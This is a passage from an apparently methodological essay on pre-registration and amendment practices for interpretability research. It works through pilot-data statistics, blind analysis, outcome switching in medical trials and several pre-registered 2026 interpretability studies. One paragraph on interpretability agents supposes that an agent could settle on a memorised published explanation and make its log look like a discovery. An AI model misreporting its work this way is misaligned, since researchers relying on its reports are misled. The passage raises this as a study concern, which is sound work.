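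Amendment 12 followed a rule in the registered plan, which required Naboulsi to change the procedure if more than 8% of the accepted citations turned out to be wrong. The rate was 4.3% in early data and 40% in the small check on the main data. Naboulsi rechecked 6,852 accepted citations, reclassified 1,836 of them as fabricated, and reported every main result with and without the correction. Because the limit was already registered, readers don't have to wonder whether Naboulsi ordered the recheck to rescue a result.

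Amendment 13 discloses a deviation that nobody had recorded in the log. The plan named 23 models, and the statistical power calculation assumed all of them, but only 12 were run because there wasn't enough computing power. Amendment 11 did reflect the smaller number, but only in a list of 12 codes for a data table. Naboulsi found the discrepancy on 4 September, after the main analysis, by comparing the registered list of models with the one the analysis had used. An entry for "tests affected" in amendment 11 might have exposed it three months earlier.

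The missing models reduced one main test's chance of detecting the registered effect from 97.5% with 23 models to 73% with 12, below the 80% that the plan required. Its null result was therefore much weaker evidence against the effect than it seemed. Naboulsi then added three of the missing models under a rule written before those models produced any data. The rule based the stopping point on statistical power, not on the estimated effect. Power rose to 83%, and the result was null again.

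This was a careful fix, but the second analysis reused the data from the first 12 models. Testing again after a null result raises the chance of a false positive, as it would if the layer-7 team tested after 40 prompts and again after 80. Here the second result was also null, so the retest did not produce a false positive, and Naboulsi reports both analyses.

The table also omits some departures from the plan. For the probe, the part of the project closest to interpretability, the registered plan named a 70-billion-parameter model as the main target. With no budget left and only a 12-gigabyte graphics card, Naboulsi used the 8-billion-parameter version, which the plan had listed as a secondary check. The registered hypothesis about the larger model therefore remains untested. Naboulsi explains this clearly in the text of the same appendix, but anyone who reads only the table will miss it.

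### Existing rules for changes

Deviations from the plan are common even in fields where researchers have pre-registered studies for years. An audit of 27 pre-registered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* found deviations in 25, and more than a third of those 25 disclosed none of them. Several groups have since proposed ways to record changes.

Registries mostly deal with changes made before researchers have access to their data. At that stage, the psychology repository PsychArchives lets them submit a new version of the preregistration, which gets its own timestamp and permanent identifier, while the old version stays in the record (*Update your preregistration*). Changes made after data access go into a separate deviation protocol, which the repository recommends submitting with the manuscript.

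This works well when a study has a clear moment when the data arrive. An interpretability team usually has the model from the start and can produce new data in seconds, so its plan has to define what counts as accessing the data. For the layer-7 team, access could mean the first time anyone runs the swap on a test prompt.

Clinical researchers use the SPIRIT checklist for trial protocols and the CONSORT checklist for published trial reports, both revised in 2025. Under SPIRIT, a protocol should include a version date and identifier, and a plan for telling the people concerned about important changes. Under CONSORT, a report should list important changes made after the trial began, with reasons, including any outcomes or analyses that were not specified beforehand.

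Goos proposes letting researchers register in stages. In his invented example, a psychologist named Reggie plans to recruit 100 people, ends up with 140, and then removes four. Reggie records both changes in a public log and registers the final version of his analysis before running it. The main test is still confirmatory, but a follow-up comparison that he adds after seeing the main result is exploratory. An interpretability team could also work in stages, first choosing the direction, then finding out which prompts the unaltered model gets right, then running the swap, and registering the next step each time.

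Goos counts a test as confirmatory if the information available beforehand was not enough to predict its outcome reliably. This is looser than a rule that nobody who shaped the change had seen results that would help them guess the outcome. If a pilot raises the chance that a prediction will succeed from 50% to 70%, for example, the team still can't predict the outcome reliably, but it has a good reason to pick that prediction over another. Goos calls this a judgement that researchers should explain to their readers. He also says there is little or no evidence on whether multi-stage registration works.

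For changes that come too late to be amendments, Lakens distinguishes five reasons in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024). Each could arise in the layer-7 experiment:

| Lakens's reason | Possible case in the layer-7 experiment |
|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | A crash destroys the results for ten prompts, and the original software is no longer available |
| Error in the plan | The plan counts layers from 1 and the code counts from 0, so "layer 7" means two different layers |
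| Missing information | The plan doesn't say what to do when the model splits a noun into two fragments |
| Violated assumption | A few prompts have enormous effects, which makes the t-test unreliable |
| False auxiliary hypothesis | The team assumed that random pushes would leave the model working normally, and they don't |

Lakens judges a deviation by its effect on the validity of the conclusion and on the severity of the test, meaning how likely the test was to expose the claim as false if it was false. Correcting the layer number could increase severity, because a swap at the wrong layer might have failed or succeeded for reasons unrelated to the claim. Choosing a new statistical test because the registered one came out just short of significance would reduce it. The record needs the date of the change and the evidence the team had at the time as well as the reason, since a team can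 discover a "violated assumption" only when it dislikes the result.

One template from psychology gives each deviation its own row, with menus for its type and reason. It also has a section for steps that the plan left ambiguous, where the researchers had to make a decision that wasn't strictly a deviation. Interpretability teams will probably need that section often, because an experiment involves so many choices.

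A stricter policy would label every claim affected by a deviation as exploratory. In Goos's account, this happens to Reggie under ordinary pre-registration. The rule is easy to apply and hard to exploit, but it treats a corrected typing error like a changed threshold, so it gives researchers a reason not to disclose deviations. Editors seem more forgiving of disclosed deviations. In a survey of 34 editors of psychology journals, these had a roughly neutral effect on their opinion of a manuscript (3.3 on a scale from 1, very negative, to 5, very positive). Deviations discovered only in peer review scored 1.3. The researchers invited 170 editors, so those who replied may care about the subject more than most.

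### Keeping both verdicts

A researcher can report the result under both the old rule and the new one instead of downgrading the claim. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) did this throughout *Principled Under Pressure*, a preprint, written with extensive help from Anthropic's Claude, on whether language models act against their own moral judgments. Its three plans have 17, 17 and 29 amendments. Reblitz-Richardson calls a change made after seeing the relevant data a fork, and reports the verdicts under both choices for each fork.

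The log also separates amendments made before any data existed from those made after the data were collected but before anyone had run the relevant analysis. Interpretability teams often save activations and analyse them many times, so they will need the second category. Amendments in it deserve less trust, because readers have only the author's word that nobody had run the analysis, and the author may have learned something about the answer from other analyses of the same data.

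One fork shows the benefits and limits of reporting both. To measure what OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would do without reasoning first, Reblitz-Richardson forced it to answer with a single letter. As a check, that letter had to match the model's freely sampled answer in at least 80% of cases. It matched in 44 of 64 cases (69%) in the first version of the check and 49 of 64 (77%) in the second, so both versions failed.

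Reblitz-Richardson then calculated that the 80% threshold had been unreasonable. The sampled answers vary at random, so even a perfect method would match them only about 74% of the time. The new threshold was 90% of that ceiling, or 66.8%, and both checks passed. The paper reports both the original failure and the later pass.

The argument about the ceiling is convincing, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 90% of the ceiling. At 95%, the limit would have been about 70.5%, and the first check would have failed again. Even at 90%, two fewer matches would have made it fail. Because the paper gives both limits and the raw figures, readers can see how much the outcome depends on a number the author chose after the results.

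Reblitz-Richardson handled a later mistake in the same way. After posting the first version of the paper, the author discovered that the sampled answers to different scenarios had shared a stream of random numbers, so they were not independent. The second version shows the original and corrected intervals side by side and marks the three places where a verdict changed. For one of the main effects, the interval went from 0.02–0.18 to 0.00–0.19.

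Few readers will check all 63 amendments, though. The paper classifies about ten as made after results that were relevant to them, and listing those first would help. The outside evidence for when the plans were fixed also varies. Reblitz-Richardson says the second and third plans were pushed before their first computations, but says only that the first was committed before any scenario existed.

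A paper with this many changes can't be labeled pre-registered or not as a whole. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, by Yang and Shi (2026), is subtitled "A Pre-registered Study", but its opening table gives the status of each of its 15 claims separately, and eight are post hoc. Yang and Shi asked language models to propose hypotheses about how changes to a neural network's design or training settings affect its accuracy. They could check every hypothesis exactly against tables of existing results. Their main finding was that one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, did better on one of the two sets of tables when it drafted many hypotheses and then selected a few in a separate step. They had registered that prediction, and it passed three tests, although all three reused the same 24 runs. Most of the robustness checks are post hoc, as are all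 the checks on why the selection works.

A measure can also change from post hoc to registered during a project. Yang and Shi's main score compares how often a model's claims are true with how often a panel of other models expected them to be true. The score was post hoc when they introduced it in stage 12, but they registered it for every stage from 12b onwards.

Yang and Shi needed a new score because the old one was biased. It came from asking the panel only how likely an effect was to be higher, and not about the alternatives. Under the old score, Claude models appeared to make better claims when given some experimental measurements to read, and registered tests had supported this in three stages. When Yang and Shi rescored the same runs with a corrected score, under a rule they had registered beforehand, the improvement disappeared. The table lists the improvement as supported under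 the old score and refuted by the rescoring.

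## What goes wrong when a prediction is changed after pilot data?

Amendments are hardest to judge when a pilot prompted them, because a pilot can reveal bugs in the code but also which prediction is likely to be confirmed. An amendment becomes a problem when the team uses the same data to choose a prediction and then to support it.

### What a pilot is safe for

The layer-7 team can use its 20 pilot prompts, which are separate from the 80 test prompts, to find bugs and run the apparatus checks in its plan. It can also measure how much the effect varies between prompts to help decide how many it needs. None of this shows the team which version of its hypothesis will do best.

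Debugging can bias the result if the team looks for bugs only when the effect is small and stops looking when the expected effect appears. Each round of repairs is then another opportunity for the expected result to appear by chance. The team can avoid this by debugging until the apparatus checks pass, regardless of how large the swap's effect is.

Picking the layer, direction, metric or threshold that looked best in a pilot is legitimate exploration. The team goes wrong when it then counts the pilot as evidence for that choice.

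### Moving the prediction to layer 9

Suppose the swap has no effect at any of the 12 layers. The team tries it at every layer on the 20 pilot prompts, finds that layer 9 looks best, and moves its prediction there. The team uses a one-sided test at the 5% level, as before. For simplicity, assume the results at different layers are independent.

If the team tests layer 9 on the same pilot prompts, it gets a false positive whenever at least one of the 12 layers passes by luck. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

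The team might instead pool the 20 pilot prompts with the 80 new ones. This seems safer, because most of the data are new. The pooled test statistic is

Z = √0.2 × M + √0.8 × Y,

where M is the pilot statistic for the chosen layer and Y is the statistic from the new prompts. The weights reflect the 20% and 80% shares of the data. If the team had chosen the layer in advance, M would average 0. But M is the largest of 12 random draws, which averages about 1.63, so Z averages about 0.73 before the new prompts have contributed anything. Its standard deviation is about 0.93, and it exceeds the usual cutoff of 1.645 about 16% of the time.

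If the team tests layer 9 on only the 80 new prompts, the chance is 5%, because the luck that made layer 9 look good in the pilot doesn't affect the new results.

In a real network, the layers are not independent. Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so much of what is present at layer 8 is still there at layer 9, and a prompt that responds strongly to the swap at one will probably respond strongly at the other. Correlation makes the 12 tests behave like fewer tests:

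| Correlation between any two layers | Pilot alone | Pilot and new prompts pooled | New prompts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 16% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The team rarely knows the correlation between layers, and neighbouring layers will be more alike than distant ones, so it can't calculate exactly how much the pilot has weakened its test. The figures in the last column don't depend on the correlation, which is a good reason to use only new prompts.

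Pooling is possible if the analysis accounts for the choice of layer. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* warns that a sequence of decisions made in response to the data invalidates a test if the statistics don't account for them. If the layers are independent, raising the cutoff for Z from 1.645 to about 2.26 would bring the false-positive rate back to 5%. This correction works only if the team counts everything it tried. A cutoff of 2.26 would be too low if the team had also compared three metrics and forgotten two of them.

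A small pilot also isn't a good way to choose a layer. Suppose layer 9 has a true effect of 0.3 and the other 11 layers have none. Under the same independence assumption, a pilot with 20 prompts would pick layer 9 only about 42% of the time. A test on 80 new prompts would then detect the effect 85% of the time, so the whole procedure would succeed about 36% of the time. If the team skipped the pilot, tested all 12 layers on all 100 prompts, and applied Bonferroni's correction, it would detect the effect at layer 9 about 64% of the time. The pilot lets the team avoid the correction, but in this example the correction reduces the chance of detecting the effect by less than the risk of choosing the wrong layer does.

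### Why the winning effect is too large

Choosing the layer with the largest pilot effect also inflates the estimate of that effect. With 20 prompts, each layer's standardised effect has a standard error of 1/√20, or about 0.22. If the true effect is zero everywhere and the layers are independent, the best of the 12 will show an average effect of 1.63 × 0.22 ≈ 0.36, which is above the 0.3 minimum in the team's plan. At least one layer will reach 0.3 about two-thirds of the time, so the minimum gives little protection against chance results from a pilot this small. With a correlation of 0.5 between layers, the best layer's average effect falls to about 0.26.

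This can ruin a power calculation. Suppose that every layer has a true effect of 0.2. The best layer in the pilot will then show about 0.56 on average. If the team uses that figure, it will calculate that 20 new prompts are enough for 80% power. But with a true effect of 0.2, the team would detect the effect less than a quarter of the time with 20 prompts, and would need 155 to reach 80% power. It would probably get a null result and conclude that its amended prediction was wrong, even though the main problem was the sample size.

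Even a pilot at a single layer can inflate the estimated effect if the team goes ahead only when the result is significant. With 20 prompts, an estimate has to be at least 0.37 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, the significant estimates average about 0.50, because the smaller ones are excluded.

The layer-7 plan avoids this by calculating its sample size from the smallest effect that counts. A pilot can still supply the standard deviation, which the team needs if it sets its minimum in raw points, but that estimate is rough too. If 20 prompts give a standard deviation of 3 points, the true value could plausibly be from about 2.3 to 4.4. To detect a minimum effect of 0.9 points, the team needs 69 prompts if the standard deviation is 3 and nearly 150 if it is 4.4, so planning for a value towards the top of the range is sensible.

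### Fresh prompts, fresh seeds and other models

The easiest remedy is to test the changed prediction on new prompts. This brings the false-positive rate back to 5% for claims about this network and this kind of prompt, provided the prompts really are new. Eighty sentences made by changing one word in each pilot sentence would probably reproduce many of the chance patterns in the pilot data.

Testing on new prompts doesn't stop a team from choosing an easy question. If the layer-7 team tries five metrics in its pilot and registers the one that makes the swap look strongest, a success on new prompts will be genuine, but readers will learn about the other four metrics only if the log lists them.

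Sealing the data also controls when the team sees them. A colleague could hold the 80 prompts until the last amendment is in the log. If the prediction then fails and the team revises it, those prompts have become pilot data, and the revised prediction needs a new set. The need for new data is easy to forget. Two of the six students in the study by Hofman and colleagues thought they should be able to keep updating a registration after seeing the test results.

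Fresh training seeds test whether the claim holds in other networks trained the same way. A prediction that the team changed to layer 9 because of one network may fail this test, since the layer can differ between seeds, as it did for Trott's attention heads. If the swap fails at layer 9 in a new network, that network might not have the direction, or the direction might be at layer 8 instead. The team could register a rule for finding the layer in each new network, using prompts it won't use for the test.

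This problem is worse with a different model, because "layer 9 of 12" has no obvious equivalent in a model with 32 layers. Before looking at the new model, the team would have to decide whether to use the same layer number, the same relative depth or a search procedure. A successful test would be good evidence that the finding is general, but a failed one wouldn't refute the claim about the original network, so a team with a narrow claim shouldn't start with a different model.

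### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

With new prompts, sealed prompts or existing models, the team could still have run the test before registering it. To avoid this, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released.

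Thomas and colleagues study research that uses language models to label data, and they don't look inside the models. They built two tasks in which the true effect was zero. In one, a model had to say whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by a person or an AI. They assumed that people wrote all of the reviews, since language models weren't yet widely available. In the other, the model read what 100 people had eaten on two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time. They imagined a dishonest researcher who wanted to find AI-written reviews, or to show that people ate less on the second day.

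They ran each task with 11 configurations, which differed in the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model saw items one at a time or in batches of ten. They counted a configuration as a successful "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI in the review task, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time in the diet task. Then they checked whether the same configuration succeeded on the next model released. Across 20 models from four companies, the hack failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diets (73%).

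Most of those comparisons looked back at models that already existed. Thomas and colleagues registered the method on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out on 31 March. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, failed on Grok 4.20. The registration didn't list GPT 5.4 among the pilot models because it had come out shortly before. The omission doesn't seem to have helped the result. Five hacks had worked on GPT 5.3, the model before GPT 5.4, and according to their published figures, all five would have failed on Grok 4.20.

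The percentages are less impressive than they sound, because the threshold for a hack in the diet task was low. Someone tossing a coin for each of 100 pairs would reach it, by choosing the second day at least 53 times, in about 31% of attempts. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable runs on this task reached it, or about a quarter. If a configuration's success on one model were unrelated to its success on the next, about three-quarters of the hacks would fail there, which is close to what happened. Only two of the 184 runs reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance.

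So in the diet task, the hacks were mostly luck, like layer 9 in the pilot, and the new model removed the advantage of having picked the luckiest one. In the review task, some of the hacks seem to have been real quirks that several models shared, and switching to a new model doesn't protect against those. About 12% of runs on that task reached the bar, so if the models were unrelated, around 88% of hacks would have failed on the new model, but only 74% did. For example, showing the reviews in batches of ten produced a hack on three successive releases.

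Thomas and colleagues also gave the dishonest researcher a strategy, such as registering the configuration with the highest score on the latest model. At least 60% of the hacks still failed. When they planted real effects in the diet data, the next model detected them about as often as the original model did on resampled data. The median wait for the next model was about ten days. They acknowledge that a researcher could privately register many configurations and reveal only one, as with any pre-registration.

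An interpretability team would need a model with public weights, so it might wait longer. It would also have to register a procedure for choosing a layer, since it can't know the right layer before the model exists. The method suits a general claim, such as "language models have a direction for grammatical number that a difference of averages can find", but it can't confirm anything about layer 9 of the team's own model.

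### Choosing the analysis blind

Sometimes a team needs to see its real data to analyse them sensibly. For example, a few prompts may have enormous effects that the plan doesn't cover. Blind analysis lets researchers look at the data while the answer is hidden. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, a summary by three advocates of the method, describes a data manager who scrambles the part of the data that contains the answer, and an analyst who works on the scrambled version until the analysis is final. The data manager then reveals the real data, and the analyst runs the analysis on them. In a study of whether IQ predicts marks in mathematics, the data manager would shuffle the marks among the students, much as Hofman and colleagues shuffled the outcomes in their depression data.

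Dutilh, Vandekerckhove and colleagues (2017) used shuffled data to revise a registered analysis plan in *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*. The rule is that people's slowest responses in simple tasks predict their mental ability better than their fastest ones do. The team had data from 916 people who had judged whether patterns contained more black or white dots and had also taken a test of working memory. After a journal approved the plan, Vandekerckhove received the data with the memory scores shuffled among the participants and made some changes to the plan. The team restored the real scores only after he had committed to the final version, and the results went against the rule.

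Vandekerckhove couldn't have chosen his changes to favour the rule, because the shuffled scores contained no information about it. Under a strict reading of pre-registration, the changes would still have made the tests exploratory, because he had seen data.

The layer-7 team could similarly hide the sign of its effect from the analyst. Suppose the registered effects on five prompts are 2.0, 2.3, 1.8, 2.2 and 9.5 points. A colleague tosses a coin for each and reverses the sign if it lands heads, so the analyst might see −2.0, 2.3, 1.8, −2.2 and −9.5. The analyst can still spot the outlier and write a rule for handling outliers without knowing which way the effect goes.

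The blinding isn't perfect. The other four values are all about 2 points from zero, which would be odd if the swap did nothing, so an analyst might guess that there is an effect. The method also depends on the analyst not rerunning the experiment, which anybody with the model and the prompts can do in minutes. Shuffled memory scores in a psychology study are harder to recover. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* recommends that somebody independent of the research do the scrambling. An interpretability team could also have that person keep the test prompts from the analyst.

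Blinding and registration work well together. In *Are Semantic Representations Stable?*, a study of how people understand words such as "most", the researchers registered their analyses, checked and adjusted them on blinded data, and posted the final version before analysing the real data. Readers can compare the two dated versions to see what the researchers changed after working with the blinded data.

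### Agents that revise until something passes

Some teams now use language models to test and revise hypotheses in an automatic loop. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HyVE, an agent that explains one component of a circuit at a time. HyVE observes the component, proposes a hypothesis about what the component does, and writes and runs an experiment to test it. If it judges that the evidence supports the hypothesis, it moves on. Otherwise, it adds the refuted hypothesis to its notes and proposes another. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) considers three to five hypotheses in each round, and took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls to explain a component.

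An agent that keeps revising its hypothesis until one passes is prone to false positives, even though learning from failed hypotheses is a sensible way to explore. If every hypothesis is wrong and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the agent will accept one within five rounds about 23% of the time, and within 20 rounds about 64% of the time. The real rates could be higher, because an agent that designs its own test and judges its own result has no fixed error rate. They could also be lower if successive hypotheses are similar and fail together.

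Khan and colleagues could measure how often HyVE was wrong because they tested it on 84 small networks built to carry out known programs. With the best of four language models, it assigned the right type of role to 79% of components. Its more detailed descriptions scored at most 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and most failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that crashed or hypotheses that the agent never resolved. With GPT-5.4, only 52% of attempts to run code succeeded. These figures suggest that a "supported" verdict in such a loop is much weaker evidence than a pass in a registered test, although they don't isolate the effect of repeated testing.

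Extra rounds may not help much either. Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six circuits that people had already explained, and it did about as well as a language model that answered once from a fixed set of experimental results. They also found signs that the agent's model, Claude Opus 4.1, had memorised at least one of the published explanations. An agent might therefore abandon several ideas of its own and settle on a published explanation it had memorised, and its log would make this look like a discovery.

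A team can let an agent revise its hypothesis repeatedly and still run a fair test. The agent explores one set of prompts with no time limit, and then the team freezes the final hypothesis and a decision rule that the agent can't change. A script then runs the test once, on prompts that the agent's tools couldn't access. The team should also keep a record of every refuted hypothesis, so that readers know how many attempts came before the final one.

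### Switched outcomes in published trials

Medical researchers have long seen predictions change between the plan and the paper. In Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, the drug did no better than a placebo on any of the protocol's two primary and six secondary outcomes. The published case for the drug relied on four new measures that the investigators introduced after an initial analysis. The drug did no better than placebo on another 15 new measures.

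*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) measured how common this is in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared each report with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial. All five journals endorsed the CONSORT standard, so the project counted openly declared changes as correct.

Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and only 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial. (*Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* quotes a slightly different tally, 357.) Researchers declared only about 14% of the outcomes they had added.

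Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

COMPare recorded discrepancies but didn't look into motives, so these counts don't show that the researchers switched outcomes to get better results. Some of the missing outcomes may have appeared in other papers. However, an earlier review cited by Goldacre and colleagues found that switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials that could be checked. Registration made these discrepancies visible but didn't prevent them, and most readers would never have compared the documents.

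### The retraction of a paper on replication

Advocates of pre-registration have made the same kind of mistake. In 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by 17 researchers, including the director of the organisation that runs the Open Science Framework. The paper reported that new social science findings replicate at a high rate if researchers use rigorous methods, including pre-registration. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer challenged it, and the journal retracted it on 24 September 2024.

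In *Retraction Note* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024), the editors give four grounds for retracting the paper. They say it misstated the hypotheses and predictions that the project was designed to test, and incorrectly said that the measures and analyses behind the claim in its title were pre-registered. They also say the authors chose outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and did not fully report their data and analyses. All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about pre-registration, but they disputed the other concerns. The journal invited them to submit a new manuscript.

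Pilot data were part of the dispute. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica Hullman (2024) describes reviewing the paper for the journal's investigation. The project had run pilot studies to find effects and then larger studies to confirm them. She found that the paper used "original discoveries" sometimes for effects from the pilots and sometimes for effects from the confirmatory studies, including in the calculations behind its claim of high replicability. The paper also claimed that the pilots were pre-registered, but she could find only a handful of those registrations. This is one reviewer's sharply critical account, and the authors don't accept all of the criticism.

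The choice between those two meanings matters for the same reason as the choice of layer 9. Some effects that look promising in a pilot will be due to luck, so a replication rate that starts from the pilots and one that starts from the confirmed effects measure different things. A registration that named the starting set would show which rate the authors had promised to report, but only to readers who compared it with the paper.

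## What have pre-registered interpretability studies found?

Five preprints from 2026, four of them single-authored, report pre-registered tests of claims about the internals of neural networks. Many of their main predictions failed or held only in part.

### Does predicting a fluid teach a network physics?

In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) trained small networks on simulations of a two-dimensional fluid whose swirling gradually dies down. Someone might claim that such a network has learned physics if a direction in its activations tracks a physical quantity. Modgil split that claim into three. A quantity is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations. It is prominent if it dominates the activations' main directions, so that someone could find it without labels. It is steerable if pushing the activations along a direction changes the quantity in the network's output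 without spoiling the rest of the output.

The first study examined a network that predicts its own internal summary of a later frame instead of the frame itself. The plan required a probe to read at least three of five quantities clearly better from the trained network than from an untrained network of the same design. This meant raising the explained share of the variation by at least 0.20 or halving the unexplained share. One of the three quantities had to be the share of the fluid's area where rotation dominates. Modgil set this condition before training because a network might read some of the other quantities from the strength of the flow alone. Two further criteria concerned the fluid's viscosity and the prominence of enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is swirling.

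The table gives the share of variation that the probe explained. It includes two control networks, one trained on invented dynamics with no physical meaning and one given only single frames.

| Quantity | Untrained | Real flow | Invented dynamics | Single frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enstrophy | 0.727 | 0.930 | 0.956 | 0.973 |
| Palinstrophy (how sharply the swirling varies) | 0.437 | 0.746 | 0.802 | 0.900 |
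| Number of vortices | 0.531 | 0.752 | 0.789 | 0.842 |
| Area where rotation dominates | 0.456 | 0.507 | 0.504 | 0.673 |
| Dissipation | 0.134 | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.191 |

The network trained on real flow passed on the first three rows but not on the fourth, so it failed the first criterion. It also failed the other two, and the verdict was "not supported". Without the condition about rotation, the same rule would have given "partially supported". That verdict would probably have been misleading, because both controls did better than the real-flow network on the first three rows. The comparison isn't quite even, because the invented dynamics changed more slowly and were easier to predict.

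The plan for this study had one amendment, committed seven minutes after the plan. The original rule for choosing training settings rejected any network that had "collapsed", meaning that it gave nearly the same activations for every input. One of the comparison networks predicts the flow directly and can't collapse, so the amendment limited the rule to networks that can. Modgil had done two very short trial runs by then but hadn't evaluated any network. The amendment didn't change any hypothesis or verdict.

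The second study grew out of an unplanned result in the first: enstrophy was prominent in the network that predicts the flow directly. After exploring this on fresh data, Modgil registered two main predictions about autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. The first was that enstrophy would be prominent in them, with a correlation of at least 0.70. The second was that VICReg, a training penalty that keeps activations varied and stops them from duplicating one another, would lower the correlation by at least 0.20. Each prediction had to hold both for autoencoders that reconstruct the fluid's velocity and for those that reconstruct its vorticity (local rotation).

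The first prediction held easily, with correlations of 0.860 and 0.799 compared with 0.380 for an untrained network. The second held for velocity, with a drop of 0.338, but not for vorticity, with a drop of 0.149. The verdict was "partially supported".

The test used newly trained networks. The vorticity networks from the exploratory phase would have passed, with a drop of 0.262 on the same sealed data. The prediction came from these earlier networks, so they unsurprisingly fitted it better than the new ones did.

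The failure is weaker evidence than it seems. The three vorticity autoencoders scored 0.709, 0.837 and 0.850 without the penalty, and 0.621, 0.649 and 0.679 with it. Because scores vary this much between training seeds, the average drop of 0.149 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the true average drop could easily be 0.20. The published interval, 0.105 to 0.193, doesn't include this variation. The penalty also made the autoencoders' reconstructions about 25 times worse, which might account for part of the drop.

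### From reading a quantity to controlling it

While preparing the third study, Modgil looked for steerable directions in 21 existing networks. None of the 84 candidates changed the output by even 0.1 log-units (about 10%) per step. One further type of direction, fitted with labels, predicted with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 how the flow's energy divides between large and small swirls, but pushing the activations along it had almost no effect.

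So Modgil designed a network that has to use such directions. It reconstructs the flow from two sources. One is a code of eight numbers, which is the only route by which information about the flow's overall strength can reach the output. The other carries the rest of the picture, but only a degraded version of the flow's shape, Modgil's term for the balance between large and small swirls. Modgil predicted in the registration that fixed rules would find a working "dial" for strength and another for shape in at least four of five newly trained networks. Three would count as partial support, and two or fewer as failure.

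All five networks had a strength dial, but only three had a shape dial, so the verdict was again "partially supported". None of the six control networks had a shape dial, which is decent evidence that degrading the other route matters. Five networks are too few to estimate the design's reliability precisely. With three successes out of five, the 95% interval for the success rate is 15% to 95%, and a design that works 80% of the time would get fewer than the required four successes about one time in four.

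A second rule for finding the shape dial also worked in three of the five networks, but not the same three. At least one of the two rules worked in every network. Modgil reports this but doesn't count it toward the verdict, because doing so would give each network two attempts.

In the second and third studies, the program loaded the sealed data only if the frozen evaluation script was running and the committed plan was unmodified. Modgil later tested whether one of the three successful networks would still have passed without a correction that the evaluation applied to every output. Using the sealed data would have meant opening them again, so Modgil ran the test on exploratory data, where the network still passed.

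*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) reports a similar gap between reading and control in a 25.7-million-parameter transformer that answers questions about cause and effect. Each question describes observations from an invented world. In the hard worlds, two quantities can rise together even though raising one would lower the other. Xun had earlier found that a probe could read the true causal structure from the network's activations, although the network answered as if correlation were causation.

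The plan was a decision tree, with a threshold and a prewritten conclusion for each outcome. Its first three checks failed. One required the relevant change in behaviour to be large enough to measure in at least 25 of 50 worlds, but it was in only 11. Another required the network's representations of two kinds of evidence to reach a similarity of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they reached less than 0.07. The 0.7 threshold was questionable, because similarity averaged only 0.43 within a single family of worlds, but the result was far below both figures. In the third check, a detector of the hard worlds didn't carry over to new kinds of world. Xun therefore stopped trying to read the answer from the activations and began changing them instead.

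The next registered test succeeded. Xun replaced the network's activations in the middle layers, at the positions that hold the observations, with those from a counterpart in which the evidence no longer misled the network. At the best site, this produced 89% of the change in behaviour that comes from removing the misleading evidence, and the test required 50%. Only 48 of the 608 worlds that Xun screened qualified for the test, so the figure describes a selected group. A practical method also wouldn't have the counterpart's activations to copy.

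The procedure in the final test used a detector to identify when the network needed correction, then shifted the network's activations along a fixed direction. It failed three of its five criteria. On 50 hard worlds, the network's answers kept a constant bias of 0.382, above the plan's limit of 0.08.

The immediate cause was the detector, which never fired in 2,400 answers about the hard worlds but fired in about 7% of answers about ordinary worlds, where it was supposed to stay off. One of the two criteria the procedure passed limited how much the intervention could change the slope of the network's responses. The change was exactly zero because there had been no intervention. Xun first concluded that the intervention had disturbed the network without helping it. The records of individual answers contradicted this, and the correction is in the log.

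The failed test did not show whether the push would have worked if the detector had switched it on. Xun wrote an amendment that removed the detector, computed a separate direction for each question, and set out in advance how to interpret each result. According to the log, Xun wrote it after the failed test but before there was any new data. The new experiment reused the same 50 worlds. Reuse would normally be a problem, but it probably wasn't here, because the detector had never fired on those worlds and the earlier test had therefore shown only how the unaltered network behaves on them.

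The bias fell to 0.311 at half strength and to 0.264 at full strength, still far above 0.08. Under the frozen rules, this result ruled out a planned follow-up experiment, and Xun didn't run it.

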